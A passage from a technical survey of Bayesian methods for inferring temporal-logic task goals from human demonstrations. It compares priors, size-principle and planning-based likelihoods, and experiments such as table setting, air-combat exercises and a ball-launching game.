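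The prior generates the three parts independently. For the global and eventual parts, it includes each candidate clause with probability 0.8, so it favors longer formulas, the reverse of a simplicity prior. With nine candidates, a formula that includes all of them is $4^9$, or 262,144, times as probable as one that includes none, whereas in the map grammar each extra connective divided the prior by 43. A high inclusion probability makes sense if whoever wrote the list of candidates chose them carefully. But a doubtful condition added to the list as a precaution also gets an 80% prior probability of being part of the goal.

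For the order part, Shah and colleagues offer three samplers, all of which begin by shuffling the subtasks:

- The single-chain prior requires the subtasks in exactly the shuffled order.
- The sets-of-chains prior goes through the shuffled list and, after each subtask, starts a new chain with probability 0.3 or continues the current one with probability 0.7. Order matters within a chain but not between chains.
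- The forest prior inserts the subtasks one at a time into a collection of trees. A subtask joins an existing tree with a weight equal to that tree's size, or starts a new tree with weight 5. If it joins a tree, the sampler repeats the choice among the branches below the root. Every subtask must come after everything above it in its tree.

To make the samplers easier to compare, the table shows what each implies for a small case with four subtasks, calculated from the settings in the paper.

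| Prior | Possible orderings | Probability of no order at all | Probability of the full chain 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average number of order clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 24 | 0 | 4.2% | 6 |
| Sets of chains | 73 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 3.4 |
| Forest | 125 | 37% | 0.0006% | 0.9 |

A forest, unlike a set of chains, can express that the tablecloth comes before the plate and the glass, which may follow in either order. But none of the samplers can give a subtask two predecessors that can occur in either order, so none can express the cooking goal "(flour and eggs) then cook". An observer with the single-chain prior would have to decide whether flour or eggs came first, and one with the forest prior would have to drop a requirement or invent one. This restriction comes from the samplers rather than the template, since Shah and colleagues define the general space of orderings as all directed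 acyclic graphs, which include the cooking goal.

### From "satisfied or not" to the size principle

The true probability of a demonstration depends on how the demonstrator moves and what the environment allows. Shah and colleagues wanted a likelihood that needs neither, and compared two. The simpler one asks only whether the trace $\alpha$ satisfies the formula:

$$P(\alpha \mid \varphi) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if } \alpha \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

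Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that allows for mistakes. This likelihood eliminates formulas that do not fit the demonstrations, but it can't distinguish among those that do. Suppose all nine candidate clauses for a table fit every demonstration. Each clause keeps its prior probability of 0.8 whether the observer has seen one demonstration or a thousand, so the probability of the formula with all nine stays at $0.8^9$, or 13%.

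The alternative is based on the size principle from the psychology of concept learning. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people a few numbers that satisfied a hidden rule and asked how likely other numbers were to satisfy it. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, people overwhelmingly settled on multiples of ten, although multiples of five fit just as well. The principle explains why. If someone draws $n$ examples at random from the members of a concept $h$, and $h$ has $|h|$ members, the probability of the examples is

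$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

as long as they all belong to $h$, and zero otherwise. There are ten multiples of ten up to 100 and twenty multiples of five, so each example doubles the odds in favour of multiples of ten. After four examples, the odds have grown by a factor of 16. It would be quite a coincidence to draw four multiples of ten if every multiple of five had been eligible.

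Tenenbaum compared three models with people's ratings. A Bayesian model with the size principle accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. Replacing the principle with a yes-or-no likelihood reduced this to 74%. Keeping the principle but always choosing the smallest concept that fits, instead of averaging over concepts, reduced it to 47%. The last result is a reason to be careful with methods that report only one highly restrictive formula.

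The argument depends on the examples being random members of the concept. If the learner picks the four numbers herself and hears "yes" each time, her own choices explain why they are all multiples of ten, and the yes-or-no likelihood is the right one. A person setting a table is somewhere in between, because she chooses an acceptable way to do it, but not at random from all acceptable ways.

To apply the principle to formulas, one would need to know how many traces satisfy each of them, and this depends on the domain. Shah and colleagues use a substitute. A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, and they treat all of these as equally likely. Only one combination makes the whole formula true, so a random trace would satisfy the formula with probability $1/2^N$. By the size principle, a trace that does satisfy it has a likelihood proportional to $2^N$. For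 two formulas that both fit, this gives

$$\frac{P(\alpha \mid \varphi_1)}{P(\alpha \mid \varphi_2)} = \frac{2^{N_1}}{2^{N_2}}$$

If the trace satisfies only $\varphi_1$, the denominator becomes $\epsilon$. Each additional clause that fits therefore doubles the formula's weight with every demonstration. The odds of including the centrepiece clause start at 4 to 1, rise to 8 to 1 after one fitting demonstration, and reach 128 to 1 after five. If all nine clauses fit all five demonstrations, the formula that contains them all has a probability of 93%. Under the simpler likelihood, its probability stays at 13% however many demonstrations there are. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), from the same group, uses the same template and likelihood.

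Shah and colleagues print a value for $\epsilon$ that is larger than 1, which can't be meant literally because it would make $1-\epsilon$ negative. They say its purpose is to make one demonstration that violates a formula cancel the contribution of four that satisfy it.

### Where doubling overcounts

Shah and colleagues don't compare the doubling rule with an exact count, but the comparison is easy for orderings. Suppose the order of $n$ subtasks doesn't matter, and a demonstrator picks one of the $n!$ orders at random. A particular chain then fits by chance with probability $1/n!$, so the size principle should multiply its weight by $n!$. The doubling rule instead doubles the weight for each of the chain's $n(n-1)/2$ order clauses.

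| Subtasks in the chain | Order clauses | Weight from doubling | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 |

The rule is exact for two subtasks but becomes less accurate as subtasks are added, because it treats the ordering clauses as independent, each with a one-in-two chance of holding. In fact, if subtask 1 comes before 2 and 2 comes before 3, then 1 must come before 3. Counting only neighbouring pairs would not fix the rule, since a chain of four subtasks would get a weight of 8 instead of 24.

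Forests have the same problem. For each subtask, let $s$ be the number of subtasks in the branch that starts with it, including itself. The exact weight is the product of $s$ over all subtasks, whereas doubling gives the product of $2^{s-1}$. The two are equal when no branch has more than two subtasks. Otherwise doubling gives too much weight to order.

The error also compounds with each demonstration, so after five in the same order, a chain of four has 135 times the weight it should have. This can matter when there are very few demonstrations, but it rarely does when there are many, because one of them soon breaks a false order. After a single walk through five places, under the sets-of-chains prior, the doubling rule makes the full chain 253 times as probable as no order at all, while the exact count makes it 30 times as probable. Both ratios seem rather high for one walk, especially the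 first.

Global and eventual clauses have no universal count to check against, and an even chance of success is often a poor guess. If the centrepiece stands in a far corner, nearly everyone will avoid it without trying, so a demonstration that avoids it is very weak evidence that the host cares. The rule still doubles the clause's weight. It does the same for clauses that could not have failed. If no menu included dessert, then "if there is dessert, bring the dessert spoon" is true of every trace, and each demonstration counts as evidence for it. A better likelihood would use the actual chance of satisfying each formula by accident. Shah and colleagues point out that their rule agrees with one such likelihood, based on random behaviour, if each clause is a fair coin toss and the demonstrator nearly always succeeds.

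### Tests in a simulated world

The first test domain is a flat map with places to visit and threats to avoid. A place too close to a threat is inaccessible, and the agent doesn't have to visit it. Shah and colleagues programmed agents with known goals, moved the five threats at random between demonstrations, and tried to recover the goals. They measured success as the number of clauses shared by the inferred and true formulas, divided by the number of distinct clauses in the two combined.

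| Scenario | Places | Required order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1, 3, 5, with 2 and 4 at any time |
| 3 | 5 | None |

They used scenario 1 to compare the two likelihoods under the single-chain prior. The size-principle version recovered the complete goal better. Its posterior also concentrated on fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated, whereas the posterior under the yes-or-no likelihood stayed spread out. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic for the nine table clauses. Scenario 1 is also a favourable test for the size principle, because its true goal has a full ordering and is about as restrictive as the template allows.

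Shah and colleagues then compared the sets-of-chains and forest priors on all three scenarios. In scenario 1, the forest prior found more of the correct orders when there were few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact goal, but the forest prior still missed some orders after 30. The single-chain prior could not be used in scenario 2 because every formula it can generate puts places 2 and 4 at fixed points in the sequence. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both of the other priors in scenario 2, and was the most probable under both in scenario 3. The forest prior gave more weight to formulas with orders that the goal did not require.

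One would expect scenario 3 to need roughly ten demonstrations. Its five places form ten pairs. If the agent visits the places in a random order each time, each pair keeps the same order in all $n$ demonstrations with probability $2^{1-n}$. On average, 0.6 pairs still look ordered by coincidence after five demonstrations, and 0.02 after ten.

Under the settings Shah and colleagues print, the forest prior is less likely to impose orders than the sets-of-chains prior, although they attribute its results to a built-in bias towards longer chains. For two subtasks, it imposes an order with probability 1/6, compared with 0.7 for the sets-of-chains prior, and the earlier table shows an equally clear gap for four subtasks. Either the experiments used other settings, or the extra orders came from somewhere else, perhaps partly from the likelihood. If place 1 happened to come before 2 and 3 in every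 demonstration, while the order of 2 and 3 varied, a forest could include both coincidental orders, but a set of chains could include only one. Each additional order doubles the weight, so forests would end up with more false orders even if their prior gave them lower probability.

The printed settings are consistent with the forest prior's failure to recover the full chain in scenario 1. That chain has a prior probability of about 1 in 169,000 under the forest prior and 1 in 70 under the sets-of-chains prior. Shah and colleagues estimated the posterior from 10,000 samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores formulas by random steps, and the sampler may not have reached the right formula. They conclude from the experiments that enough evidence can override a prior's bias. Scenarios 2 and 3 support this, but scenario 1 does not for the forest prior, at least with 30 demonstrations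 and this search.

Inference on an ordinary desktop computer averaged 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. As a baseline, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, an earlier method that searches through signal temporal logic formulas from short to long and needs both good and bad examples. With three clauses it finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas captured none of the required behaviour. With five and ten clauses it had not finished after 24 hours. This is good evidence that exhaustive search is impractical for goals of this length. It is less informative about the Bayesian part of the method, because TempLogIn also had to find thresholds and had no template that already matched the answer.

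### Seventy-one dinner tables

For the real task, six people set a table 71 times in total, with up to eight pieces: a large plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. The pieces needed depended on the menu, and marks on the table showed where each belonged. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists. A piece counted as placed when its position and angle were within fixed tolerances.

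Shah and colleagues defined the true goal as keeping both wrists from coming too close to the centrepiece, putting every piece that the menu requires in its place, and placing the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The order matters because the three are stacked in some arrangements. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set. With the forest prior, the inferred formula had additional ordering constraints. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the MAP formula required the fork before the spoon, an order that only four demonstrations broke.

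Nobody had asked for the fork first, but people are consistent about such things, perhaps because they work from left to right or think of the fork as the main piece. In scenario 3 of the simulation, coincidental orders vanished quickly because each run was drawn independently. Here, the same six people contributed all 71 demonstrations, and their habits persist from one demonstration to the next. The likelihood treats the demonstrations as independent, so it counts one person's habit as new evidence each time she sets the table.

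The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the formula with the extra order had the highest posterior probability. That depends on how heavily the four violations counted, which the printed value of $\epsilon$ does not determine. The search may also have missed a better formula.

Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true goals in the simulated and dinner-table domains. This measure penalises an unnecessary ordering clause only slightly. The true dinner-table goal has twelve clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of the plates and the bowl. A formula with these twelve clauses plus one for the order of the fork and spoon scores 12/13, or 92%, but would reject four dinner tables that the demonstrators had set correctly.

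How much this matters depends on what the formula is for. Shah and colleagues call such orders "extra" instead of incorrect, because a robot that obeys them still sets an acceptable table. That is fair for a robot that only has to do the task, provided it can always put the fork down first. But a robot judging someone else's work would wrongly reject an acceptable table set in a different order, and judging whether a task was done correctly was the original motivation for the method.

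### Learning from labelled failures

Demonstrations with the label "unacceptable", which only the extended version can use, need a likelihood of their own. The reasoning is the same as for acceptable ones. Of the $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, all but one make the formula false. A formula that correctly rejects a failure therefore gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^N}{2^N - 1}$$

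This is 2 for one clause, 1.33 for two and 1.001 for ten. A failure counts heavily against formulas that accept it but hardly distinguishes among long formulas that reject it. Shah and colleagues note that, for formulas with many clauses, this likelihood is nearly the same as the yes-or-no likelihood.

In the earlier table example, the host accepts trace 1 and rejects trace 2, in which the bowl came early and a hand touched the centrepiece. Suppose the only candidates are the order rule, the centrepiece rule, and both together, with equal prior probability.

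| Formula | Weight from trace 1 | Weight from trace 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| Centrepiece only | 2 | 2 | 30% |
| Both | 4 | 1.33 | 40% |

The failure alone slightly favours the single-clause explanations, but the acceptable trace reverses this. A second acceptable trace like the first would raise "both" to 57%. Since both faults occur in the same trace, the shift comes entirely from the size principle, under which an acceptable trace is less likely to satisfy both rules if only one was needed.

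### Judging air-combat exercises

Shah and colleagues tested the extended version on simulated combat exercises of the kind air forces use to train pilots. Each exercise has 18 friendly aircraft, of which eight are escorts, eight attack ground defences and two strike a target. An expert acting as mission commander reviewed 24 simulated exercises and recorded whether each of three objectives was met: gaining air superiority, destroying the target within a time window, and losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The propositions included levels of enemy and friendly losses, whether the strike aircraft came under fire, and whether the target was hit.

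The true formulas are unknown here, so Shah and colleagues measured how well the inferred formulas predicted the expert's verdicts on exercises not used in training. They compared the formulas with neural networks, including a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The table reports F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and equal 1 for perfect predictions. The formulas were inferred with the sets-of-chains prior.

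| Training examples | Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Successes and failures | Formulas | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Successes only | Transformer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Successes only | Formulas | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With both kinds of example, the transformer did better on two of the three objectives. The preprint of the extended version had compared the formulas only with older recurrent networks, and they did better than all of those networks, which mostly learned to predict the most common outcome. The article's conclusion still describes the method as closer to the expert than supervised learning, but its results no longer support that claim in general. Each test group had only six exercises, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

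The evidence favours the formulas more strongly when training includes only successes. The transformer then labelled every exercise a success and so detected no failures, while the formulas detected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures for the three objectives. The transformer's result is unsurprising because it was trained on only one label, but anyone who has only successful demonstrations faces this problem. The formulas also rejected some successes, and they scored lower than the transformer for air superiority.

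The formula inferred for limited losses contains requirements that the objective does not need. The vocabulary already has a proposition for friendly losses below 25%, so a single clause, "always below 25%", would express the objective. The MAP formula, inferred from all 24 exercises, includes this clause and five more: the strike aircraft must never come under fire, must never be shot down, must enter the target phase and must release their weapons, and the friendly side must shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. These things tend to happen in missions that go well, and Shah and colleagues say the requirements about weapons and enemy losses were inferred because they often occurred together with success.

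The doubling rule makes this kind of mistake likely. Each successful mission that satisfies both formulas favours the six-clause formula by a factor of 32, while each failed mission that violates both favours the one-clause formula by a factor of just under 2. The prior also favours the longer formula, because it is four times as likely to include a clause as to omit it. A commander who reads the result can strike out the five unnecessary clauses, which she couldn't do with a transformer, but only because she already knows the objective.

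### Explaining a difference between two sets of plans

Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, use Bayesian inference to find temporal formulas that describe how two sets of plan traces differ. They describe earlier methods as summarising a single set of traces by finding formulas that all of them satisfy. Ankit Shah and Julie Shah also co-wrote the paper.

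In the table example, "eventually the bowl is down" summarises traces 1 and 2 well, because both satisfy it, but it doesn't explain how they differ. "No bowl until the plate is down" and "the centrepiece is never touched" each explain the difference. Contrasting two groups of traces removes many of the idle prohibitions that remain when there are only successes. For example, if nobody in either group lit the candle, "never light the candle" is true of both groups, so it drops out.

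It also removes requirements that both groups share. Suppose two hosts both insist that every guest gets a plate, but only one cares about the order. A formula for the difference between their tables would mention the order and omit the plates. It would correctly explain how the hosts differ, but a robot that took it as the goal could serve dinner without plates.

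## Likelihoods that model how the agent plans

Comparing two groups of plans can remove idle rules from a formula, but an observer usually has only one group. She can still compare what the agent did with what it could easily have done instead. If the centrepiece stands between the cupboard and the table and everyone walks around it, they probably have a reason, whereas avoiding it when it stands in a far corner is little evidence of one. Neither the yes-or-no likelihood nor the doubling rule distinguishes these cases. To do so, the observer needs a model of the room that includes the available actions and their results, and some assumption about how people choose among those actions.

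### Comparing success with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, assume very little about how people choose. Their demonstrator only has to satisfy the specification at least as often as someone who picks actions at random. Let $s$ be the share of the demonstrations that satisfy a formula $\varphi$, and let $r$ be the rate at which random actions would satisfy it. Many probability distributions over traces have the success rate $s$. They choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions about the behaviour. It multiplies the random probability of every successful trace by one factor and that of every failed trace by another:

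$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = P_{\text{random}}(\xi) \times \begin{cases} s/r & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ (1-s)/(1-r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For $n$ demonstrations, and with equal priors, this leads to

$$P(\varphi \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(n\Big[s\ln\frac{s}{r} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}\Big]\Big) \quad \text{if } s \geq r$$

and to zero if $s < r$. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. If every demonstration succeeds, $s$ is 1 and the weight is simply $(1/r)^n$. The table shows the weights after five demonstrations.

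| Chance of success with random actions | All five succeed | Four of five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 910 |
| 50% | 32 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 0 |

The doubling rule would give every single-clause formula the value in the middle row, 32. The bottom row is more accurate for the centrepiece in the far corner. A hard-to-satisfy formula that one of the five demonstrations violates can also outweigh an easy formula that all five satisfy, by 910 to 32.

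The condition $s \geq r$ excludes goals that the demonstrator achieves less often than chance. Without it, if a robot always avoids lava, "enter the lava" would have the same weight as "avoid the lava", because the robot's success rates of 0 and 1 on these goals are equally far from chance.

This likelihood also handles a clause that another clause already implies. Suppose the milk is in the fridge. "The milk gets to the table" and "the fridge opens and the milk gets to the table" have the same chance rate, because the milk can't get to the table unless the fridge opens. The extra clause doesn't raise the formula's likelihood, whereas the doubling rule would multiply the formula's weight by 32 after five dinners.

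The weakness is overfitting. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several formulas, each stricter than the last, fit the same demonstrations, the strictest always has the highest weight. The strictest possible formula accepts only the demonstrated traces. For example, a walker on a grid who chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has $4^{10}$ possible walks. If five different walks are demonstrated, a random walker would produce one of them about once in 210,000 attempts, and the formula that accepts only those five has a weight of $4 \times 10^{26}$.

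A prior based on description length would prevent this. Listing five walks at 20 bits each takes 100 bits, which divides the prior probability by about $10^{30}$ and more than cancels the gain. But the method gives every candidate the same prior, so it depends on a hypothesis space that leaves such formulas out.

The test used a space of this kind, with 930 candidate rules generated by a small grammar. A robot on a grid was already given rules to reach a recharging tile and stay out of lava. From five demonstrations, it had to learn a third rule, to dry off before recharging if it had stepped in water. The method picked the right rule. This shows that very few examples can be enough for the likelihood to identify a rule that depends on what the robot did earlier, although the grammar contained the exact rule and nothing that simply memorised the demonstrations.

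Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also fitted an ordinary state-based reward to the simpler task of recharging and avoiding lava. The reward worked on the original grid, but when they removed one recharging tile, the route with the highest reward went through the lava.

### Judging choices instead of outcomes

Luck can mislead an observer who only checks whether a demonstration succeeded. Suppose someone who wants to reach C can take a bridge, which is open 90% of the time, or cross a frozen lake, where the ice holds 10% of the time. A person who chooses between them at random reaches C half the time. Suppose also that the observer expects someone with this goal to get there 80% of the time. The table compares three ways of assigning probabilities to what might happen.

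| What happens | Random choice | Chance-corrected | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, open | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Bridge, closed | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Lake, ice holds | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Lake, ice breaks | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Someone who takes the bridge and finds it closed has still made the sensible choice, but in the chance-corrected column her failure counts against the goal by a factor of 2.5. A lucky crossing of the lake counts in favour by a factor of 1.6. These numbers imply that the ice holds for 31% of the people who want to reach C, but the chance that it holds does not depend on where they want to go.

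Only the person's choice differs in the last column, where she takes the bridge 87.5% of the time. Finding the bridge closed now supports the goal by a factor of 1.75, and the lucky crossing counts against it by a factor of 4.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested a more extreme case. An agent can try to reach a good state or not try, and trying works 1% of the time. Its goal is always to be in the good state. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the agent tried at every step and succeeded once. A search that scored formulas by the states that occurred found the true goal in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned a formula that nothing can satisfy, which explained the states as well as the true goal did. When the search scored formulas by the agent's actions, it found the true goal in all 20 runs.

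Kasenberg and Scheutz's method scores each formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of steps one would have to skip for the trace to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting less. A hand that brushes the centrepiece for one step therefore has a lower violation cost than one that rests on it all evening. The method looks for formulas whose violation cost is much lower for the demonstrator than for random behaviour, and prefers short ones. It doesn't produce probabilities, and the user must decide how much extra explanatory power justifies adding a symbol, which in Bayesian terms means choosing the strength of the prior.

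The action-based method is also slow. Its runs took about nine hours on average in a second example, a cleaning robot in a world with 77 states. They never returned the formula that generated the behaviour, because simpler ones such as "the room is always clean" explained it about as well.

### Maximum causal entropy

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, show how to calculate probabilities like those in the last column for longer tasks. The word "causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on what will happen later. Among all policies with a given success rate that respect this limit, they choose the least committed one. It follows from a calculation that starts at the end of the task and works backwards:

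- A complete trace has value $\theta$ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.
- The value $Q$ of an action is the average value of the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
- The value of a situation in which the agent has to choose is $V = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(a)}$, a smooth version of taking the best action.
- The agent chooses action $a$ with probability $e^{Q(a) - V}$.

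The number $\theta$ determines how strongly the agent prefers success. When $\theta$ is zero, the agent acts randomly, and as $\theta$ grows, its policy approaches the best possible one. $Q$ is $0.9\theta$ for the bridge and $0.1\theta$ for the lake. Setting $\theta$ to 2.43 makes the agent take the bridge 87.5% of the time, which gives the required success rate of 80%.

A temporal formula can depend on everything that has happened, so the calculation needs a separate state for every possible history. With four actions, each with two possible results, ten steps allow $8^{10}$ histories, or about 1.1 billion, and each further step multiplies this number by eight.

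Most of these histories do not need separate treatment. If the formula forbids lava and the agent has stepped in it, no later action can satisfy the formula. If two histories leave the agent in the same place with the same things left to do, they have the same possible futures. A binary decision diagram, a compact data structure from hardware verification, removes decisions that make no difference and merges identical branches. Removing a decision requires a small correction, because a choice among $k$ actions with equal value $V$ has value $V + \ln k$ rather than $V$.

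Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the size of the diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the task, and that the running time is polynomial in the task's length, the size of the world and the size of the automaton that tracks the formula. The method therefore handles long histories efficiently, but it can still be slow for complicated goals because the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

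In the main test, the agent has ten steps on a grid with the same recharging, lava and water rules as before, and slips to the left with probability 1/32. One of the six demonstrations fails because the agent keeps slipping and has no time to dry off, and the observer doesn't know which one. The table gives the natural logarithm of each goal's likelihood relative to random action.

| Candidate goal | Log-likelihood |
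|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Dry off before recharging | −10 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava, dry off | −2 |
| Recharge, dry off | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true goal ranks first despite the failure, with a likelihood $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times that of the runner-up. Yet two of its three parts score worse than random action when considered alone, so an observer who tested the rules one at a time would have kept only "recharge". Someone who only wanted to avoid lava would presumably have stayed well away from it, whereas these demonstrators went near it to reach a destination.

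The experimenters also tested a single demonstration, in which an agent heads for a yellow tile, slips and fails. Under the causal model, the true goal, to reach yellow while avoiding red, was more than three times as likely as random action or either half of the goal alone. Under the earlier chance-corrected model, the true goal ranked last. This is good evidence for the causal model, but the experimenters had fixed the success rate at 90%, and estimating it from this one demonstration would have given zero.

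The comparison with random action still includes no prior over goals. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave the choice of prior open but consider good priors essential for avoiding overfitting, particularly with only one or two demonstrations. Planning also still requires a lot of computation. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) applies the approach to large spaces of automata and lists faster approximate planners as the first requirement for wider use.

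### From desires to intentions to walks

Psychologists have used a similar idea to model how people interpret one another. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' model of the map with three places uses three steps to turn a desire into a walk. The first step lists every sequence of visits that would satisfy the desire, and they call each sequence an intention. The desire "A and C" has two intentions, A before C and C before A, while "A then C" has only one.

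The second step chooses an intention $I$ with probability

$$P(I) \propto e^{U(I)/\tau}$$

where the utility $U$ is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of the walking, and a smaller $\tau$ means a more careful chooser. The third step plans an efficient route for the chosen intention. To get the likelihood of a walk, the observer adds up its probability over all the intentions that the desire allows:

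$$P(\text{walk} \mid \text{desire}) = \sum_I P(\text{walk} \mid I)\,P(I \mid \text{desire})$$

This sum explains why a single walk from A to C can favour "A then C", whose likelihood was twice that of "A and C" in the first worked example. In one of their scenes, A and C are equally far from the start, so the two intentions of "A and C" each have probability one half. A second walk in the same order raises the likelihood ratio from two to four.

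The factor depends on the map. Suppose A lies on the way to C, so that visiting A first saves four units of cost, and let $\tau$ be 1. Someone who doesn't care about order would visit A first 98% of the time, so the walk would provide almost no evidence that order matters.

The prior matters too. The map grammar gives "A and C" twice the prior probability of "A then C", so observing one walk only makes the two equally probable. Canonical forms give them equal prior probability, so one walk is enough to favour "A then C".

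To see whether people reason this way, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 participants 19 pictures. Eight showed a single walk, and eleven showed walks on two days. For each picture, participants rated three possible desires from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely"). The researchers compared these ratings with two models that were identical except that one used the planning likelihood and the other used a yes-or-no likelihood.

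The planning model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92, and the yes-or-no model's at 0.80. The scenes involving order show why they differ. After one walk from A to C, participants favoured "A then C" over "A and C", and after two identical walks they favoured it more strongly. The planning model's predictions follow the same pattern. The yes-or-no model's predictions do not change after the second walk, because every desire that fitted the first walk also fits the second.

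So people seem to consider what the walker could have done instead. The size of the advantage is less certain, since the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from 0.009 to 0.18. The experimenters also removed pairs of walks that no efficient agent would take, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret someone who wanders.

### Scoring every possible shot

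A similar likelihood works for goals that return a score. In the ball-launching game that Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2025, each attempt is a single shot. The player chooses a power from 1% to 100% and an angle in whole degrees, then watches the ball bounce off shelves, conveyor belts and portals. There are only 36,000 possible shots, so a computer can simulate them all.

Participants invented goals for five levels of the game. For example, one person gave ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for breaking a box. Participants then recorded at least six attempts at each goal. A language model translated the resulting 394 goals into scoring programs, which the researchers checked. The inference study used 354 of them, leaving out goals with fewer than six attempts or with at most one score above zero.

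The method turns each goal into a probability for every shot:

1. It simulates all the shots and scores each one with the goal's program.
2. It normalises the scores and blends each with the scores of similar shots, so that a near miss gets some credit.
3. It gives each shot a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, where $T$ determines how reliably a player picks good shots.

The likelihood of a goal is the product of the probabilities of the player's attempts under that goal. If nearly every shot would score, each shot has a low probability, whereas a small target concentrates the probability on a few shots. Hitting a small target is therefore stronger evidence for the goal, much as the size principle would suggest, even though the calculation doesn't count clauses.

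Davidson and colleagues then gave the method a player's attempts and two to eight goals from the same level, including the player's own. It chose the right goal more often than chance for every number of options. With four options, it beat chance on all ten versions of the levels. They describe its performance as far from perfect.

The fitted model suggests why. On held-out goals, the average negative log-likelihood of a shot was 9.61 under the model, compared with 10.49 under random shooting. A real shot was therefore only about 2.4 times as probable under the model (geometric mean). Many players aimed at targets they could not reliably hit. Players' average scores were clearly lower for goals whose best shots left little room for error (the correlation between sensitivity to error and average score was −0.52).

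The study set no prior over goals, and the true goal was always among the options. It therefore tested whether the likelihood can distinguish finished programs. Open-ended inference also requires this, but it is much harder because an observer with no list must come up with the right program too.

### When the demonstrator is teaching

All of these likelihoods describe someone who is trying to achieve a goal. Yet many demonstrations are lessons. A cook who is teaching may wash her hands with exaggerated care after touching raw chicken, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, point out. They model a teacher who first works out what an observer would infer from each possible trace $j$, and then favours traces that reveal the true goal $R$:

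$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \;\propto\; P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P_{\text{observing}}$ is the posterior of an observer who thinks the teacher is simply doing the task, and a larger $\alpha$ means a more determined teacher.

In their first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half collected the reward, and the other half had to show a partner where it was. One goal lay up and to the right and another lay to the right, so going right first would have fitted both. People who were showing took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those who were only collecting the reward, even though reaching the goal would have shown where the reward was anyway. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, to the lower right, and this swerving was not among the model's predictions.

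The second experiment, again with 60 people, used coloured tiles, some safe and some penalised. People who were doing the task took short routes, while those who were showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and stepped back and forth between safe colours. An observer who expects efficiency would see this as bad planning. But a standard learning program that assumed people were simply doing the task learned the tile values better from those who were showing it.

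An observer can learn more from demonstrations if she knows they are meant to teach. For example, she might see two walks that each visit A and then C, on a map where the routes in either order are equally long. The possible goals are "A then C", "C then A" and "A and C", with equal priors. If the walker is merely doing the task, the two walks favour "A then C" over "A and C" by 4 to 1. A teacher who wanted to convey that order doesn't matter would usually show one walk in each order. With $\alpha = 1$, this teacher would show A before C both times with probability 1/12, so the same two walks would favour "A then C" by 12 to 1.

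Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching has the opposite effect. A diner who always puts down the fork before the spoon out of habit would seem to be showing that the order matters, and the observer would be three times too confident after two dinners. The players in the ball game may have mixed ordinary play with teaching. Davidson and colleagues note that some people may have recorded a range of outcomes on purpose, which their model would treat as poor aim.

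### Learning from detours

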